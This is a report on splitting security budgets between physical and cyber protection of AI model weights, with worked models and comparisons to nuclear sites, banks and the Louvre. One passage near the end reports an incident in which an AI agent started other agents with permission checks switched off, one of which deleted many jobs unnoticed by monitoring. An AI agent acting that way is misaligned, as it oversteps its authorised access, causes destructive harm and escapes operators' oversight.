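| Remote / leased / campus, $ million | Chance for an attacker who picks the easiest route | Expected thefts a year at fixed rates |
|---|---|---|
| 89 / 11 / 0 | 10.1% | 0.121 |
| 95 / 5 / 0 | 18.0% | 0.118 |
| 60 / 30 / 10, in proportion to the starting chances | 18.1% | 0.186 |
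| 33 / 33 / 33 | 30.8% | 0.309 |

With these curves, preparing for an attacker who chooses which site to target is clearly safer than preparing for attacks at fixed rates. If the attacks turn out to come at fixed rates, the owner suffers only about three extra thefts in a thousand years. An owner that prepares for fixed rates leaves the leased site at 18 percent, and an attacker who can choose will go there. The advantage would be smaller if some sites were very expensive to protect and very rarely attacked.

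### Opening another site

The developer considers a third site in a poorly guarded building, where the chance of physical theft is $0.5e^{-c/10}$. With the same $100 million, the best split against an attacker who picks the easiest route becomes about $78 million for remote protection, $9 million for the leased site, $14 million for the new site and nothing for the campus. The attacker's chance of success rises from 10.1 to 12.7 percent. Protecting the new site leaves less money for the other routes, so the weights become easier to steal everywhere except the campus.

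The owner could instead hold the chance at 10.1 percent by spending $16 million on the new site, without cutting spending on the other routes. If an attempt is certain, this is cheaper than accepting the extra 2.6 points of risk whenever a theft would cost more than about $620 million. The $16 million belongs in the business case for the site, along with rent and electricity.

Removing a site has the opposite effect. If the developer takes the readable weights out of the leased site, it can spend $98 million on remote protection and $2 million on the campus, and the attacker's chance of success falls to 8.4 percent.

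Bier and Gutfraind have a useful term for this, defensibility, which measures how much a modest investment improves the outcome. They define it as

$$D(a,b) = \frac{V(a,b) - V(a,0)}{U},$$

where $V(a,b)$ is the value that survives an attack of strength $a$ when the defender has invested $b$, and $U$ is the value with no attack. They point out that a system with many valuable targets may have low defensibility, because an attacker who finds one target protected can switch to another. A developer with ten poorly guarded sites is in that position. Bringing all ten down to 10.1 percent would cost $160 million, more than the whole budget, and it would be better to have fewer copies.

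### How far the answer depends on guesses

Nobody knows the real curves. The next table shows how the best split of the original $100 million shifts as one guess changes at a time, assuming the attacker can choose between physical and cyber attacks.

| Changed guess | Remote | Leased | Campus | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 11 | 0 | 10.1% |
| Cyber money works twice as well (25 instead of 50) | 69 | 21 | 10 | 3.7% |
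| Cyber money works half as well (100 instead of 50) | 97 | 3 | 0 | 22.7% |
| Leased site starts at 60 percent | 83 | 17 | 0 | 11.3% |
| Campus starts at 20 percent | 84 | 10 | 6 | 11.1% |
| Returns fall off faster: $0.6/(1+x/50)$ and so on | 95 | 5 | 0 | 20.6% |

Remote protection gets most of the budget in every row, from 69 to 97 percent. The second and third rows show that when cyber spending works better, the owner should give it a smaller share, because the remote route then needs less money to reach the level of the others. An owner that hears of a much better security product should therefore probably not increase the cyber share.

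The last row replaces the exponential curves with one of the Gordon–Loeb families. Both kinds of curve start at the same chance of a successful attack and fall at the same rate for the first dollar, so no early test could tell them apart. But after $100 million of security spending, the attacker's chance of success is twice as high under the Gordon–Loeb curves. The choice of curve affects that chance more than it affects the best split of the budget.

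The fixed-rate answer is even more sensitive to the guesses. If physical attempts at each site happen once a year instead of once every ten years, the best split moves from 95, 5 and 0 to about 66, 22 and 11. If they happen once a century, all the money goes to remote protection. No public source gives a reliable rate for attempts to steal weights from buildings.

The levelling rule also assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt. An attacker who tries each of the three routes once, independently, has a 27 percent chance of succeeding against the 89, 11 and 0 split, but 21 percent against a 66, 22 and 11 split. Against such a persistent attacker, the last few points of risk at the campus are worth removing because doing so is cheap. A failed break-in should put the owner on alert, so few attackers will get three full attempts, but a patient state agency might get more than one.

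An owner can deal with this by testing a split against several sets of guesses. If the original guesses are right, a split of 80, 15 and 5 leaves the attacker a 12.1 percent chance, two points worse than the best split. But it does much better if either building is riskier than guessed. If the leased site really starts at 60 percent, it leaves 13.4 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for the 89, 11 and 0 split. If the campus really starts at 20 percent, the figures are 12.1 and 20 percent. The 80, 15 and 5 split does slightly worse if cyber money works half as well as expected, leaving 27.0 percent compared with 24.6.

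Owners can also improve the guesses by hiring testers to attempt the remote route and by using the Sandia measure of guards and barriers as a starting point for the physical routes. Both methods estimate the chance of theft at current spending. Estimating how much more spending would reduce that chance is harder because it requires testing before and after a purchase. An owner that tests only once a year, after buying everything, will learn how safe it is but not which purchases helped.

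### Costs that come in lumps

The curves above allow the owner to spend any sum on any route. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that real purchases often come in whole pieces, but argue that a firm can usually spread out the spending, sell equipment it no longer needs or let staff go. Those arguments work better for software licences and analysts than for buildings, because a half-built wall doesn't slow an intruder.

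Suppose the only useful improvement at the leased site is a guarded cage that costs $15 million, $4 million more than the best split allots to the site. Buying it leaves $85 million for remote protection, and the attacker's chance is 11.0 percent, compared with 10.1 percent under the best split. Without the cage, the attacker's chance at the site is 30 percent, so the owner should buy it.

If the cage costs $40 million, buying it leaves $60 million for remote protection, and the attacker's chance of success is 18.1 percent. That is better than leaving the site at 30 percent, but removing the readable weights from the building lowers the chance to 8.4 percent. When a single purchase takes up this much of the budget, the owner has to compare whole plans, including one with no readable weights at the site, instead of shifting money one million dollars at a time.

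Fixed costs also weaken the 37 percent bound. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost $F$ raises the best total spending, as a share of the expected loss $vL$, by $F/vL$, and that if $F$ is large enough, the firm should spend nothing.

An owner must also decide whether to buy a large item now or wait. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods, allows the breach curve to jump, and concludes that an expected change in technology could lower the best level of investment. A developer that expects much better protection in the next generation of chips might reasonably hold back on expensive measures for the current one, though the weights remain exposed while it waits.

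Physical work often favours the opposite choice. Bier and Gutfraind liken designing for cheap upgrades to buying an option on better protection later, citing warships built with room for new defences. A developer planning a data centre could leave space for a second barrier and lay out the network to allow one-way links. It would pay a small part of the cost now and the rest only if it decides to aim for a higher security level.

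### Measures that protect several routes

Some measures lower the chance of theft by every route, such as encryption with well-guarded keys, a shorter access list or a programme against insider threats. Powell treats the same problem for governments, which can guard individual sites or spend on border defence and intelligence that protect all of them. In *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, Haphuriwat and Bier (2011) study when each approach is preferable. Bier and Gutfraind cite that work to support the point that hardening individual assets is sometimes less effective.

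In the worked budget, suppose a $20 million programme halves the attacker's chance of success on all three routes. The developer splits the remaining $80 million into about $72 million for remote protection and $8 million for the leased site. The attacker's chance of success falls from 10.1 to 7.0 percent.

The developer should pay at most about $41.6 million for this programme. Halving the chance of a successful remote attack by other means would cost $34.7 million, and doing the same for the leased site would cost $6.9 million. Halving the chance at the campus adds nothing to this total yet, because the campus isn't the easiest route.

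Suppose the programme costs $38 million. The head of cyber security turns it down because that department can halve the remote chance for $34.7 million. The head of physical security would turn it down too, since it is worth at most $6.9 million to that department. But the company as a whole should buy it. A developer that sets separate cyber and physical budgets and lets each department choose its own purchases will refuse good shared measures in this way. It should decide on shared measures before it divides the rest of the budget.

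Another shared decision is how to split spending between keeping attackers out and finding and removing them. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) models a defender who first hardens a set of computers, then receives imperfect alarms and spends the rest of the budget on cleaning up. In this model, the more accurate the alarms are, the more the defender should spend on prevention, because accurate alarms let it direct a smaller clean-up budget to the right machines.

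In their model, the defender's losses grow with the time that each computer stays compromised. With weights, removing an intruder helps only while the thief is still copying. If an egress limit stretches the theft over nine days, a team that can remove an intruder within two days is therefore well worth paying for.

### Buying a security level instead

An owner may reasonably refuse to calculate an optimum, because the Gordon–Loeb condition for the total budget requires a dollar estimate of the loss if the weights are stolen. In the worked example, which assumes one certain attempt by a choosing attacker, the right total is $100 million if a theft would cost about $594 million, and about $174 million if it would cost $2 billion. Few developers could say which loss estimate is closer, and losses on that scale are arguably the kind that Gordon and Loeb excluded.

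The alternative is to choose a target, such as a maximum chance of theft, and calculate the cost of meeting it. In the example, reducing the chance to 5 percent costs about $149 million. By that point all three routes are equally likely to succeed, and each further halving of the chance costs another $48.5 million. A board can use these figures to see what a stricter target would cost, but they are only as accurate as the curves.

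The owner might instead aim for a security level such as SL3. It then lists the required measures that each site lacks, prices them and buys them. The ratio of physical to cyber spending depends on which measures were missing, so one developer should not try to match another's. A developer in good cloud data centres will spend nearly everything on systems and staff, while one that has just bought an old warehouse may spend more on the building.

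This approach doesn't require curves, which is a big advantage when nobody can estimate them. But the split then depends on the chosen level instead of on estimates. An owner can pick a level that is too low for the attackers it faces, or pay for measures whose benefit is far smaller than their cost. A level designed to stop criminal groups also gives no guidance on protecting an especially exposed site beyond that level.

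The owner should probably combine the methods by first paying for the baseline on every copy and any good shared measures, then using the levelling rule to divide the remaining money among the sites and systems that are still easiest to attack. If the money does not cover the baseline, the owner should buy the missing measures in the order that closes the easiest attack routes first, even though buying the cheapest measures first would complete more controls sooner.

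### Signs of a bad division

Dividing the budget equally is a mistake. In the table above, giving a third of the money to each route leaves the remote route at 30.8 percent and pushes the leased site down to 1.1 percent, far lower than necessary. Giving half to cyber security and half to the two buildings is better but still leaves 22 percent. In Liu and colleagues' own numerical tests, their game-based method did better than equal, partial, random and full-coverage schemes. They also point out that if a defender protects only the most valuable targets, an attacker who learns of this will attack the others.

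Another bad sign is a ratio that stays the same from year to year. Suppose the developer opens the third site but keeps the split that was right for its old sites, with $89 million for remote protection and $11 million for buildings. Even if it divides the $11 million perfectly between the leased site and the new one, the attacker has a 22.5 percent chance of succeeding at either, compared with the 12.7 percent the developer could have reached with a new split. A developer should recalculate the split when it opens or closes a site or moves weights, and after any large change in what attackers can do.

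Companies also tend to shift security spending in response to the latest incident. Suppose somebody breaks into the campus and takes some laptops, and the company responds by moving $20 million from remote protection to campus security. The chance of physical theft at the campus drops from 10 to 1.4 percent, but the chance of remote theft rises from 10.1 to 15.1 percent. An attacker who chooses the easier route is now more likely to succeed than before the break-in.

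If the company learns from the break-in that the campus was at 20 percent all along, it should move only about $6 million there, including about $1 million from the leased site.

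## What owners of nuclear sites, banks and museums spend, and what their reviews found

The splits in the worked budget came from invented curves. Published accounts show what real owners chose to spend, though not whether they chose well. Few owners report their spending on guards and computer security in a comparable form. The US government comes closest because Congress approves much of the money line by line.

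### The US nuclear weapons budget

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, runs the laboratories and plants that design, build and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. It employs about 60,000 people, mostly at eight sites. Its budget has one line for Defense Nuclear Security and another for information technology and cybersecurity. The table gives both in millions of dollars by fiscal year, which starts in October of the previous calendar year. Figures from 2025 onwards come from *Weapons Activities*, the Department of Energy's budget request for 2027. Earlier figures come from a Department of Energy (2024) table that doesn't separate cybersecurity from other computing.

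| Fiscal year | Defense Nuclear Security | Information technology and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 872 | 446 | not separate |
| 2024 | 1,038 | 578 | not separate |
| 2025 | 1,084 | 598 | 331 |
| 2026 | 1,245 | 688 | 357 |
| 2027 (requested) | 1,306 | 935 | 450 |
| 2031 (planned) | 1,413 | 1,012 | 507 |

Defense Nuclear Security spends mostly on physical protection. More than half of its 2027 budget request, $689 million, is for a force of over 2,200 armed officers. Another $251 million is for fences, sensors, access controls, explosive-sniffing dogs and defences against drones. The rest is for vetting staff and issuing badges, handling classified documents, searching for listening devices, measuring and counting nuclear material, and planning and testing security.

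The cybersecurity part of the other line includes $203 million for work at individual sites, about 86 percent of which goes on staff, and $246 million for shared services such as a round-the-clock monitoring centre, hired attackers who test the networks, and common login systems. The remaining $485 million pays for ordinary computing, including classified networks and emergency communications. Some of that makes the agency more secure, but the agency would need most of it even if nobody ever attacked.

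The cyber share therefore depends heavily on what one counts:

| Comparison, 2027 request | Cyber share |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity against guards and physical security systems only | 32% |
| Cybersecurity against all of Defense Nuclear Security | 26% |
| The same, with the armed convoys that move weapons and material added to the physical side | 19% |
| The whole computing line against Defense Nuclear Security | 42% |

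The second row is probably the fairest single figure, at roughly $3 of mostly physical security for every $1 of cybersecurity. Using the two headline lines instead gives a cyber share that is far too high.

The balance is moving slowly towards cybersecurity. The 2027 request would raise cybersecurity funding by 26 percent in one year and Defense Nuclear Security funding by 5 percent, but Congress may approve less. For 2025 the administration asked for $1,180 million for Defense Nuclear Security and $646 million for computing, and Congress gave about 8 percent less for the first and 7 percent less for the second.

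### Sites with different things to guard

Sites differ widely, which the national total doesn't show. The next table gives the 2027 request for three of them, in millions of dollars. The site accounts don't separate cybersecurity from other computing, so the last column overstates the cyber share for every site and is useful only for comparing sites.

| Site | Main work | Defense Nuclear Security | Computing and cybersecurity | Computing share |
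|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Weapons design and plutonium cores | 161 | 57 | 26% |
| Livermore | Weapons design and research | 103 | 95 | 48% |
| Kansas City | Non-nuclear parts | 52 | 41 | 44% |

Los Alamos, which handles plutonium on an industrial scale, spends nearly three times as much on Defense Nuclear Security as on computing. The other two sites are much closer to an even split. The split can also change at a single site. In 2023, Livermore had $79 million for security and $47 million for computing, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2024). Computing was then 37 percent of the total, and its share rose to 48 percent in four years.

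Another part of the Department of Energy, the Office of Science, publishes a clearer split between physical and cyber security, with guards, alarms and cybersecurity in one table. The office runs ten civilian research laboratories and three federal sites. Its *Safeguards and Security* lists a 2027 request of $202.5 million, including $89.1 million (44 percent) for cybersecurity. The share was 43 percent in both 2025 and 2026.

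The Office of Science's security funding pays for nearly 550 physical security staff and 170 cybersecurity staff. This is about $206,000 per physical security staff member and $524,000 per cybersecurity staff member, presumably because cybersecurity buys far more software and outside services per person. Labour makes up about 90 percent of physical security needs. Comparing headcounts would make physical security seem dominant, although spending on the two is not far from even.

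These accounts suggest that the physical share of security spending rises with the amount of dangerous material on site. The evidence is thin because it comes from one department, and because the Office of Science also guards some weapons-grade material at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Still, it is a reason not to treat 26 or 44 percent as a norm for others.

### Banks

Large banks disclose some information about their cybersecurity spending but almost nothing about what they spend on guards. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told shareholders in April 2019 that it spent nearly $600 million a year on cyber defence and had more than 3,000 employees working on it in some way. He gave no figure for guards, vaults and branch alarms, so the bank's split between cyber and physical security is unknown. The $600 million figure is also old and depends on what the bank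 counted as cyber defence.

Surveys of security budgets don't show how banks divide spending between physical and cyber protection, because they usually go to heads of information security, who often don't run the guards. A bank is in some ways a better comparison for an AI developer than a weapons plant is, because most of its money exists as records that a thief can attack from abroad, and its many branches share the same systems. But a bank can sometimes stop or reverse a fraudulent transfer, whereas a developer can't recall a stolen copy of its weights.

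### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, is the NNSA plant that processes and stores highly enriched uranium. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the outside wall of the uranium store. They painted slogans on the wall and hammered at it before a guard stopped them, but they did not get inside.

The site had already bought the usual measures, including sensors, cameras and an armed force. That August, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that guards had responded badly to the alarms, that important equipment was out of order, and that managers had relied on temporary measures instead of making repairs. The inspector general also faulted the contractors and their federal overseers for missing early signs of trouble.

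In Sandia's terms, the sensors detected the intruders but the site didn't interrupt them in time, largely because the guards were slow to check the alarms. Faster repairs and more realistic drills would have helped more than another fence. Both come out of operating budgets, which are easier to cut than a construction project because the results are less visible.

Old equipment is still a problem across the weapons complex. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy describes security systems well past their designed lifetimes and asks for 32 percent more for physical security systems than Congress provided in 2025. It also wants to replace its ageing central system, Argus. Y-12 still does some of its uranium work in a building that doesn't meet modern security standards. The replacement building is now due in 2032 at a cost of $10.35 billion, though security is only one of several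 reasons for building it.

A recent project at Y-12 seems more relevant to protecting weights. Congress provided $50 million in 2024 and $54 million in 2025 to shrink the plant's high-security area. A smaller area needs less fence and fewer patrols for as long as the plant operates. Keeping fewer copies of a model also reduces how much there is to protect, at a much lower price.

### The Louvre theft

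On 19 October 2025, thieves used a truck-mounted basket lift to reach a window of the Louvre in Paris and left within minutes with French crown jewels. *The Louvre urged to speed up security upgrades in audit* (Associated Press, in the Lethbridge Herald, 2025) puts the loss at $102 million, and *Louvre heist a 'deafening wake-up call'* (Connor, 2025) puts it at €88 million.

France's public auditors, the Cour des comptes, had been examining the Louvre for a year when the theft happened. They had finished their interviews by early September, but approved the final text eleven days after the theft. *L'établissement public du musée du Louvre* (2025) covers 2018 to 2024, when the museum spent €105.4 million of its own money on buying art, €63.5 million on refurbishing galleries and €59.5 million on restoring the palace. It spent €26.7 million on maintaining the building and bringing it up to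 standard, and only part of that went on security equipment. The Art Newspaper (2025) quotes the auditors as finding "considerable delays in the deployment of security equipment".

The museum wasn't short of money. Its statutes reserve 20 percent of ticket income for buying art, and ticket income reached €124.5 million in 2024. If all of that counted, the rule would have set aside about €25 million that year, nearly as much as the museum spent on maintenance and standards in seven years. This is the kind of fixed ratio the previous section warned about. The amount reserved for art grew automatically with the number and price of tickets while the technical systems wore out.

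An official audit in 2017 had also warned the museum that its protection systems were inadequate and ageing, and that an attack could have dramatic consequences. Years later the museum was still at the stage of technical studies. Its supervising ministry could have pressed the museum to act, but in 2022 the only indicator on progress with technical works was removed from the museum's performance contract, and one on creating a new department of art was added.

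In 2014 France's national cybersecurity agency found that the password to a server running the Louvre's video surveillance was "Louvre", the newspaper Libération reported after the theft. *Lies from the Louvre about security*, in La Tribune de l'Art, quotes the auditors on the museum's own risk map, which listed 58 risks and rated only three as critical, all of them in IT security, although the thieves came in through a window.

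The managers had ranked the computer risk above the physical risk, but they had not overspent on computers, because they had not paid to fix either one. The auditors describe information systems as a low priority until recently, with a worrying backlog that the museum is now trying to clear. A weak password on a camera server also affects both kinds of protection, since an intruder who controls the cameras can help somebody at the window, though nothing suggests that the thieves did this.

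The auditors made ten recommendations in November 2025. The ones that bear on security were:

- From 2026, scrap the rule that reserves ticket income for buying art.
- Carry out the renovation plan without delay and give it first call on the museum's own money.
- By June 2026, reform the investment committee so that it helps to choose between projects.
- By the end of 2026, create a full department for information systems.

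The first two phases of the Louvre's renovation plan will cost an estimated €481 million over ten years, which the auditors consider low. To fund them, the auditors point to €130 million already received from licensing the museum's name to a museum in Abu Dhabi, and about €180 million more due in 2027 and 2032. The total, about €310 million, is less than two-thirds of the estimate. The Louvre also wants a new entrance, whose estimated cost rose from €450 million to €667 million.

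The museum moved quickly on cheaper measures after the theft. Its leaders told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that they would start more than twenty emergency measures by December. These included a security coordinator reporting to the museum's president, barriers to keep people away from the most sensitive buildings, and earlier installation of perimeter cameras. A coordinator's salary is tiny beside €26.7 million, so lack of money can't explain why the museum didn't already have one. At a later hearing there, a committee member blamed failures of governance, including uneven attention to security while more flattering projects went ahead.

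The Louvre was not unusual among French museums. In its opinion on the culture budget, the French Senate judged most of them insufficiently prepared for burglary and noted that nobody had yet funded the security plan they need.

### What RAND learned from seven inspection regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared seven US regimes that make firms adopt security standards, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

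The researchers found that a regime needs an authority with enough staff and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Where one of these is weak, fewer firms comply and security gaps are more frequent. The Louvre fits this finding. It had a supervising ministry and knew what it needed to do, but the ministry had stopped measuring progress and there was no penalty for delay. Y-12 fits the finding less neatly, because it operated under one of the strictest sets of rules in the country. Its overseers had the power to inspect and still missed the broken equipment, so how well inspectors check matters as much as whether they check.

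Mitch and colleagues then sketched four approaches for AI developers and rated them. The table condenses their ratings.

| Approach | Who checks | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Government, through audits, site inspections and its own attempts to break in | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | An outside assessor, plus regular scans for weaknesses | Medium | Medium |
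| Certification run by the industry | An outside assessor, whose findings an industry committee reviews | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Nobody has to | Low | None imposed |

The researchers think only the first approach is likely to set requirements that could stop state attackers, because firms can withdraw from the others if the rules become too demanding. They also expect it to cost industry the most. They favour requirements proportionate to a firm's risk and its capacity to meet them.

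These ratings are judgements without dollar figures. Most of the burden probably comes from meeting the standard rather than from the inspection. For example, the outside review required by the grid rule CIP-014 costs little compared with a guarded perimeter. If so, a developer that already plans to reach SL3 would pay little extra to prove it had done so, but the regime would be very expensive for a developer that had not planned to reach it.

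### How far these ratios apply to weights

The nuclear ratio depends partly on how many sites there are, and the NNSA figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose an owner spends $F$ on cybersecurity that all sites share, $s$ on cybersecurity at each site and $g$ on guarding each site. With $n$ sites, the cyber share is

$$\frac{F + ns}{F + n(s+g)}.$$

Dividing the 2027 request evenly among eight sites gives $F$ = $246 million, $s$ = $25 million and $g$ = $163 million. The table applies the same costs to other numbers of sites.

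| Sites | Physical, $ million | Cyber, $ million | Cyber share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 272 | 62% |
| 4 | 653 | 348 | 35% |
| 8 | 1,306 | 450 | 26% |
| 16 | 2,612 | 653 | 20% |

The threat is the same in every row. The real sites differ a great deal in size, and an owner with one site would surely need a smaller monitoring centre, so the first row overstates the cyber share. The share still falls towards about 13 percent as sites are added, because each extra site adds more than six times as much spending on guarding as on cybersecurity.

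Using one digital control across many sites saves only some of the cost of protecting each site. At the NNSA, 45 percent of cybersecurity money goes to the sites themselves, mainly for staff. A developer with uniform systems should spend less at each site because it can write a rule once and apply it everywhere, but using a different cloud partner or type of chip adds back some of that cost.

For a developer, $g$ should include only the guarding that the weights require beyond what the chips would need. In an invented example where $F$ is $50 million, $s$ is $2 million and $g$ is $5 million, the cyber share is 74 percent with four sites and 47 percent with twenty. A developer might therefore end up near the nuclear agency's ratio just by keeping readable weights in too many buildings.

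What is being stolen matters even more than the number of sites. A hacker can steal a warhead's design over a network, but someone has to physically carry away its uranium or a crown jewel, which justifies heavy spending on guards to stop them. Over half of the attack vectors RAND lists for stealing weights are remote. Applying nuclear sites' ratio of physical to cyber spending to weights would mean paying for guards on a route that most attackers don't use.

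Some nuclear security spending has no close counterpart in protecting model weights. The NNSA is seeking $587 million in 2027 for secure transport, which uses its own federal agents, aircraft and armoured vehicles because weapons are exposed when they are moved. A developer can usually send encrypted weights electronically instead.

Other spending has a less direct equivalent for model weights. The agency budgets $65 million for measuring and counting its nuclear material so that it can notice a loss. Museum staff would see an empty case at once, but counting files would not reveal that someone had stolen a copy of the weights. The equivalent control is a complete record of every time anyone reads or moves the weights, which belongs in the cyber budget even though it serves the same purpose as a physical inventory.

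The Office of Science, with a cyber share of 44 percent, is probably the nearest public comparison for a developer, since much of what it protects is research data on shared networks. But its guards also protect 94,000 staff and visitors across 1,500 buildings, which it would have to pay for even if it had no secrets. A developer whose weights sit in a few well-run data centres should therefore expect a cyber share above 44 percent, while one that has just taken over a poorly guarded building could reasonably fall below that for a year or two.

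## What independent reviews of AI developers check and what they have found

No public account of how a frontier developer protects its weights seems to be as detailed as the published findings of France's public auditors on the Louvre or of the US Department of Energy's inspector general on Y-12. The evidence so far consists of ratings that unnamed people described to a newspaper, one developer's account of its own security, and a few outside reviews that mostly examined something else.

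An independent review can help an owner divide a security budget. The chances of theft in the worked budget were guesses, and reviewers who try the theft routes themselves can replace some of those guesses with measurements. The measurements cover only the routes they try and the sites they visit, so a reader has to know both before relying on the result.

### The December 2026 ratings

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, based on two unnamed sources. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, also told the Financial Times that neither is fully at SL3, according to the Free Press Journal (2026). She may be describing the same assessments as the unnamed sources, in which case her statement is not separate evidence.

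None of the three outlets that relay the story in detail says who the assessors were, who hired them, when they did the work, which sites they covered or whether anyone tried to enter a building. These gaps make "just below SL3" hard to use. RAND lists 262 controls for SL3, and a company that lacks three of them could get the same description as one that lacks forty. A single rating for a whole company also hides differences between its sites, which matter because a thief needs to get into only the weakest one.

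The missing date matters because the companies' security keeps changing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarises an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. He wrote that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, and that it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Without a date, readers can't tell whether the rating takes this work into account. The figure of 18,000 is also of little help unless readers know how serious the vulnerabilities were and how many remain.

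According to ProtoThema, OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, but the reported reply included nothing that an outsider could check. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security on which government and industry have to cooperate. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema reports, and Anthropic came close to conceding it.

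### What Anthropic publishes about itself

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's February assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, has a short appendix on weight security. Anthropic says its programme protects the weights of its stronger models against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It sorts possible attacks into six categories, one of which is physical attacks, and then lists ten "notable" controls:

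- Three limit where the files can go. They are egress limits, a block on saving weights outside approved cloud storage, and separation between networks of different sensitivity.
- Five limit who can reach the files. They are approval by a second employee, hardware login keys, a list of approved devices, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects commands from unapproved network locations.
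- The other two are a list of programs allowed to run on employees' devices, and central monitoring with automatic alerts.

None of the ten controls in the appendix protects a building. This doesn't mean Anthropic neglects physical security, since it calls the controls "notable" and doesn't present them as a complete inventory, and it pays for many of its guards through its rent. But an outsider can't learn from the appendix what would stop a physical attack. Anthropic had emphasised the same kind of measure in its May 2025 report on the standard, naming egress limits, software controls on staff devices, two-person approval and change management.

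Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, finds that the 186-page report's appendix on weights lists the same ten controls as in February. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without revealing which six. In February it had marked a redaction on only one, the rule that a second employee must approve access. The company may have become more open about having caveats, or it may have found more of them.

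These redactions are understandable, because a public list of weak points would help a thief, but they also remove what a budget holder would most like to know. In the earlier example with three routes, an egress limit cut the chance of theft from about 21 percent to about 6 percent. If the redacted caveat were that the limit doesn't yet apply at two sites, the copies held there would lose most of that benefit.

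Anthropic also describes, by the blog's account, why protection will get harder:

- New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in quality.
- Models improve faster than defences do, which helps attackers.
- As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through its public service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The first of these bears on the choice of sites, since a developer that rents wherever it finds capacity inherits whatever protection is there.

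The August report also shows that a listed control may have gaps in practice. Anthropic wasn't logging one employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered this from the missing jobs rather than from a monitoring alert. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this, but its monitoring of AI agents still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. The incident didn't involve theft, and agent monitoring is separate from the security monitoring that protects weights, but reviewers should check the security monitoring for similar gaps.

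In both reports, Anthropic says its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new attack techniques. In August it added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of protecting against them. Its admission about itself is credible because Anthropic had little to gain from it. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence, since Anthropic can't inspect their systems and the claim makes its own position look normal. The claim does match the ratings in the Financial Times, but those cover only one competitor.

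### How Anthropic's standard differs from SL3

Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), does not cover the same attackers as RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. The table compares the exclusions in the February Risk Report with RAND's classes.

| Attacker | Anthropic's ASL-3 | RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Covered | SL3 |
| Employee with no way of getting access to systems that process weights | Covered | SL3 |
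| Employee who has such access or can request it | Not covered | SL3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | Not covered | SL4 |
| State programme that targets the company | Not covered | SL4 or SL5 |

The two standards conflict in the third row. SL3 should probably stop an insider who abuses existing access. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders", which a footnote defines by access rather than skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. A developer could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. The Financial Times' sources put Anthropic in roughly that position.

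The standard also covers fewer people as the access list grows. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees. If 100 of them can request access, the standard covers the other 2,900. If 1,000 can, it covers 2,000, and the developer is in a much worse position even though it can still truthfully say that insiders are out of scope. Readers therefore need to know how many people that statement excludes. Anthropic's second-approval rule is aimed largely at these excluded employees, so the company does more about them than its definition requires.

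In February Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but didn't require it for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A separate version of Claude for national-security customers runs in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work, where every user needs a security clearance and an accredited network. A review of Anthropic's weights would have to specify which models and versions it covers.

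Earlier versions of the policy listed specific required controls, which Anthropic dropped because it found them too rigid. A site can pass a checklist and still be unable to stop an attacker, which is a reason to set goals instead. But outsiders can check a list more easily than they can judge whether the company is "highly protected against most attackers", and Anthropic now mostly makes that judgement itself.

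### The dispute over cloud partners' staff

Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly, so other companies' employees can get physically close to machines that run them. In an online argument about whether Anthropic was meeting its own standard, critics charged that this put it in breach. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, and they argued that people at a company hosting the weights could attempt it with hardware already in their building. On this view, a developer can protect its weights no better than its cloud providers do.

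An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they could tell, the weights were highly protected against every group the standard covers. In the employee's view, those groups include partner staff who can physically reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. The employee added that the decision was not theirs and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

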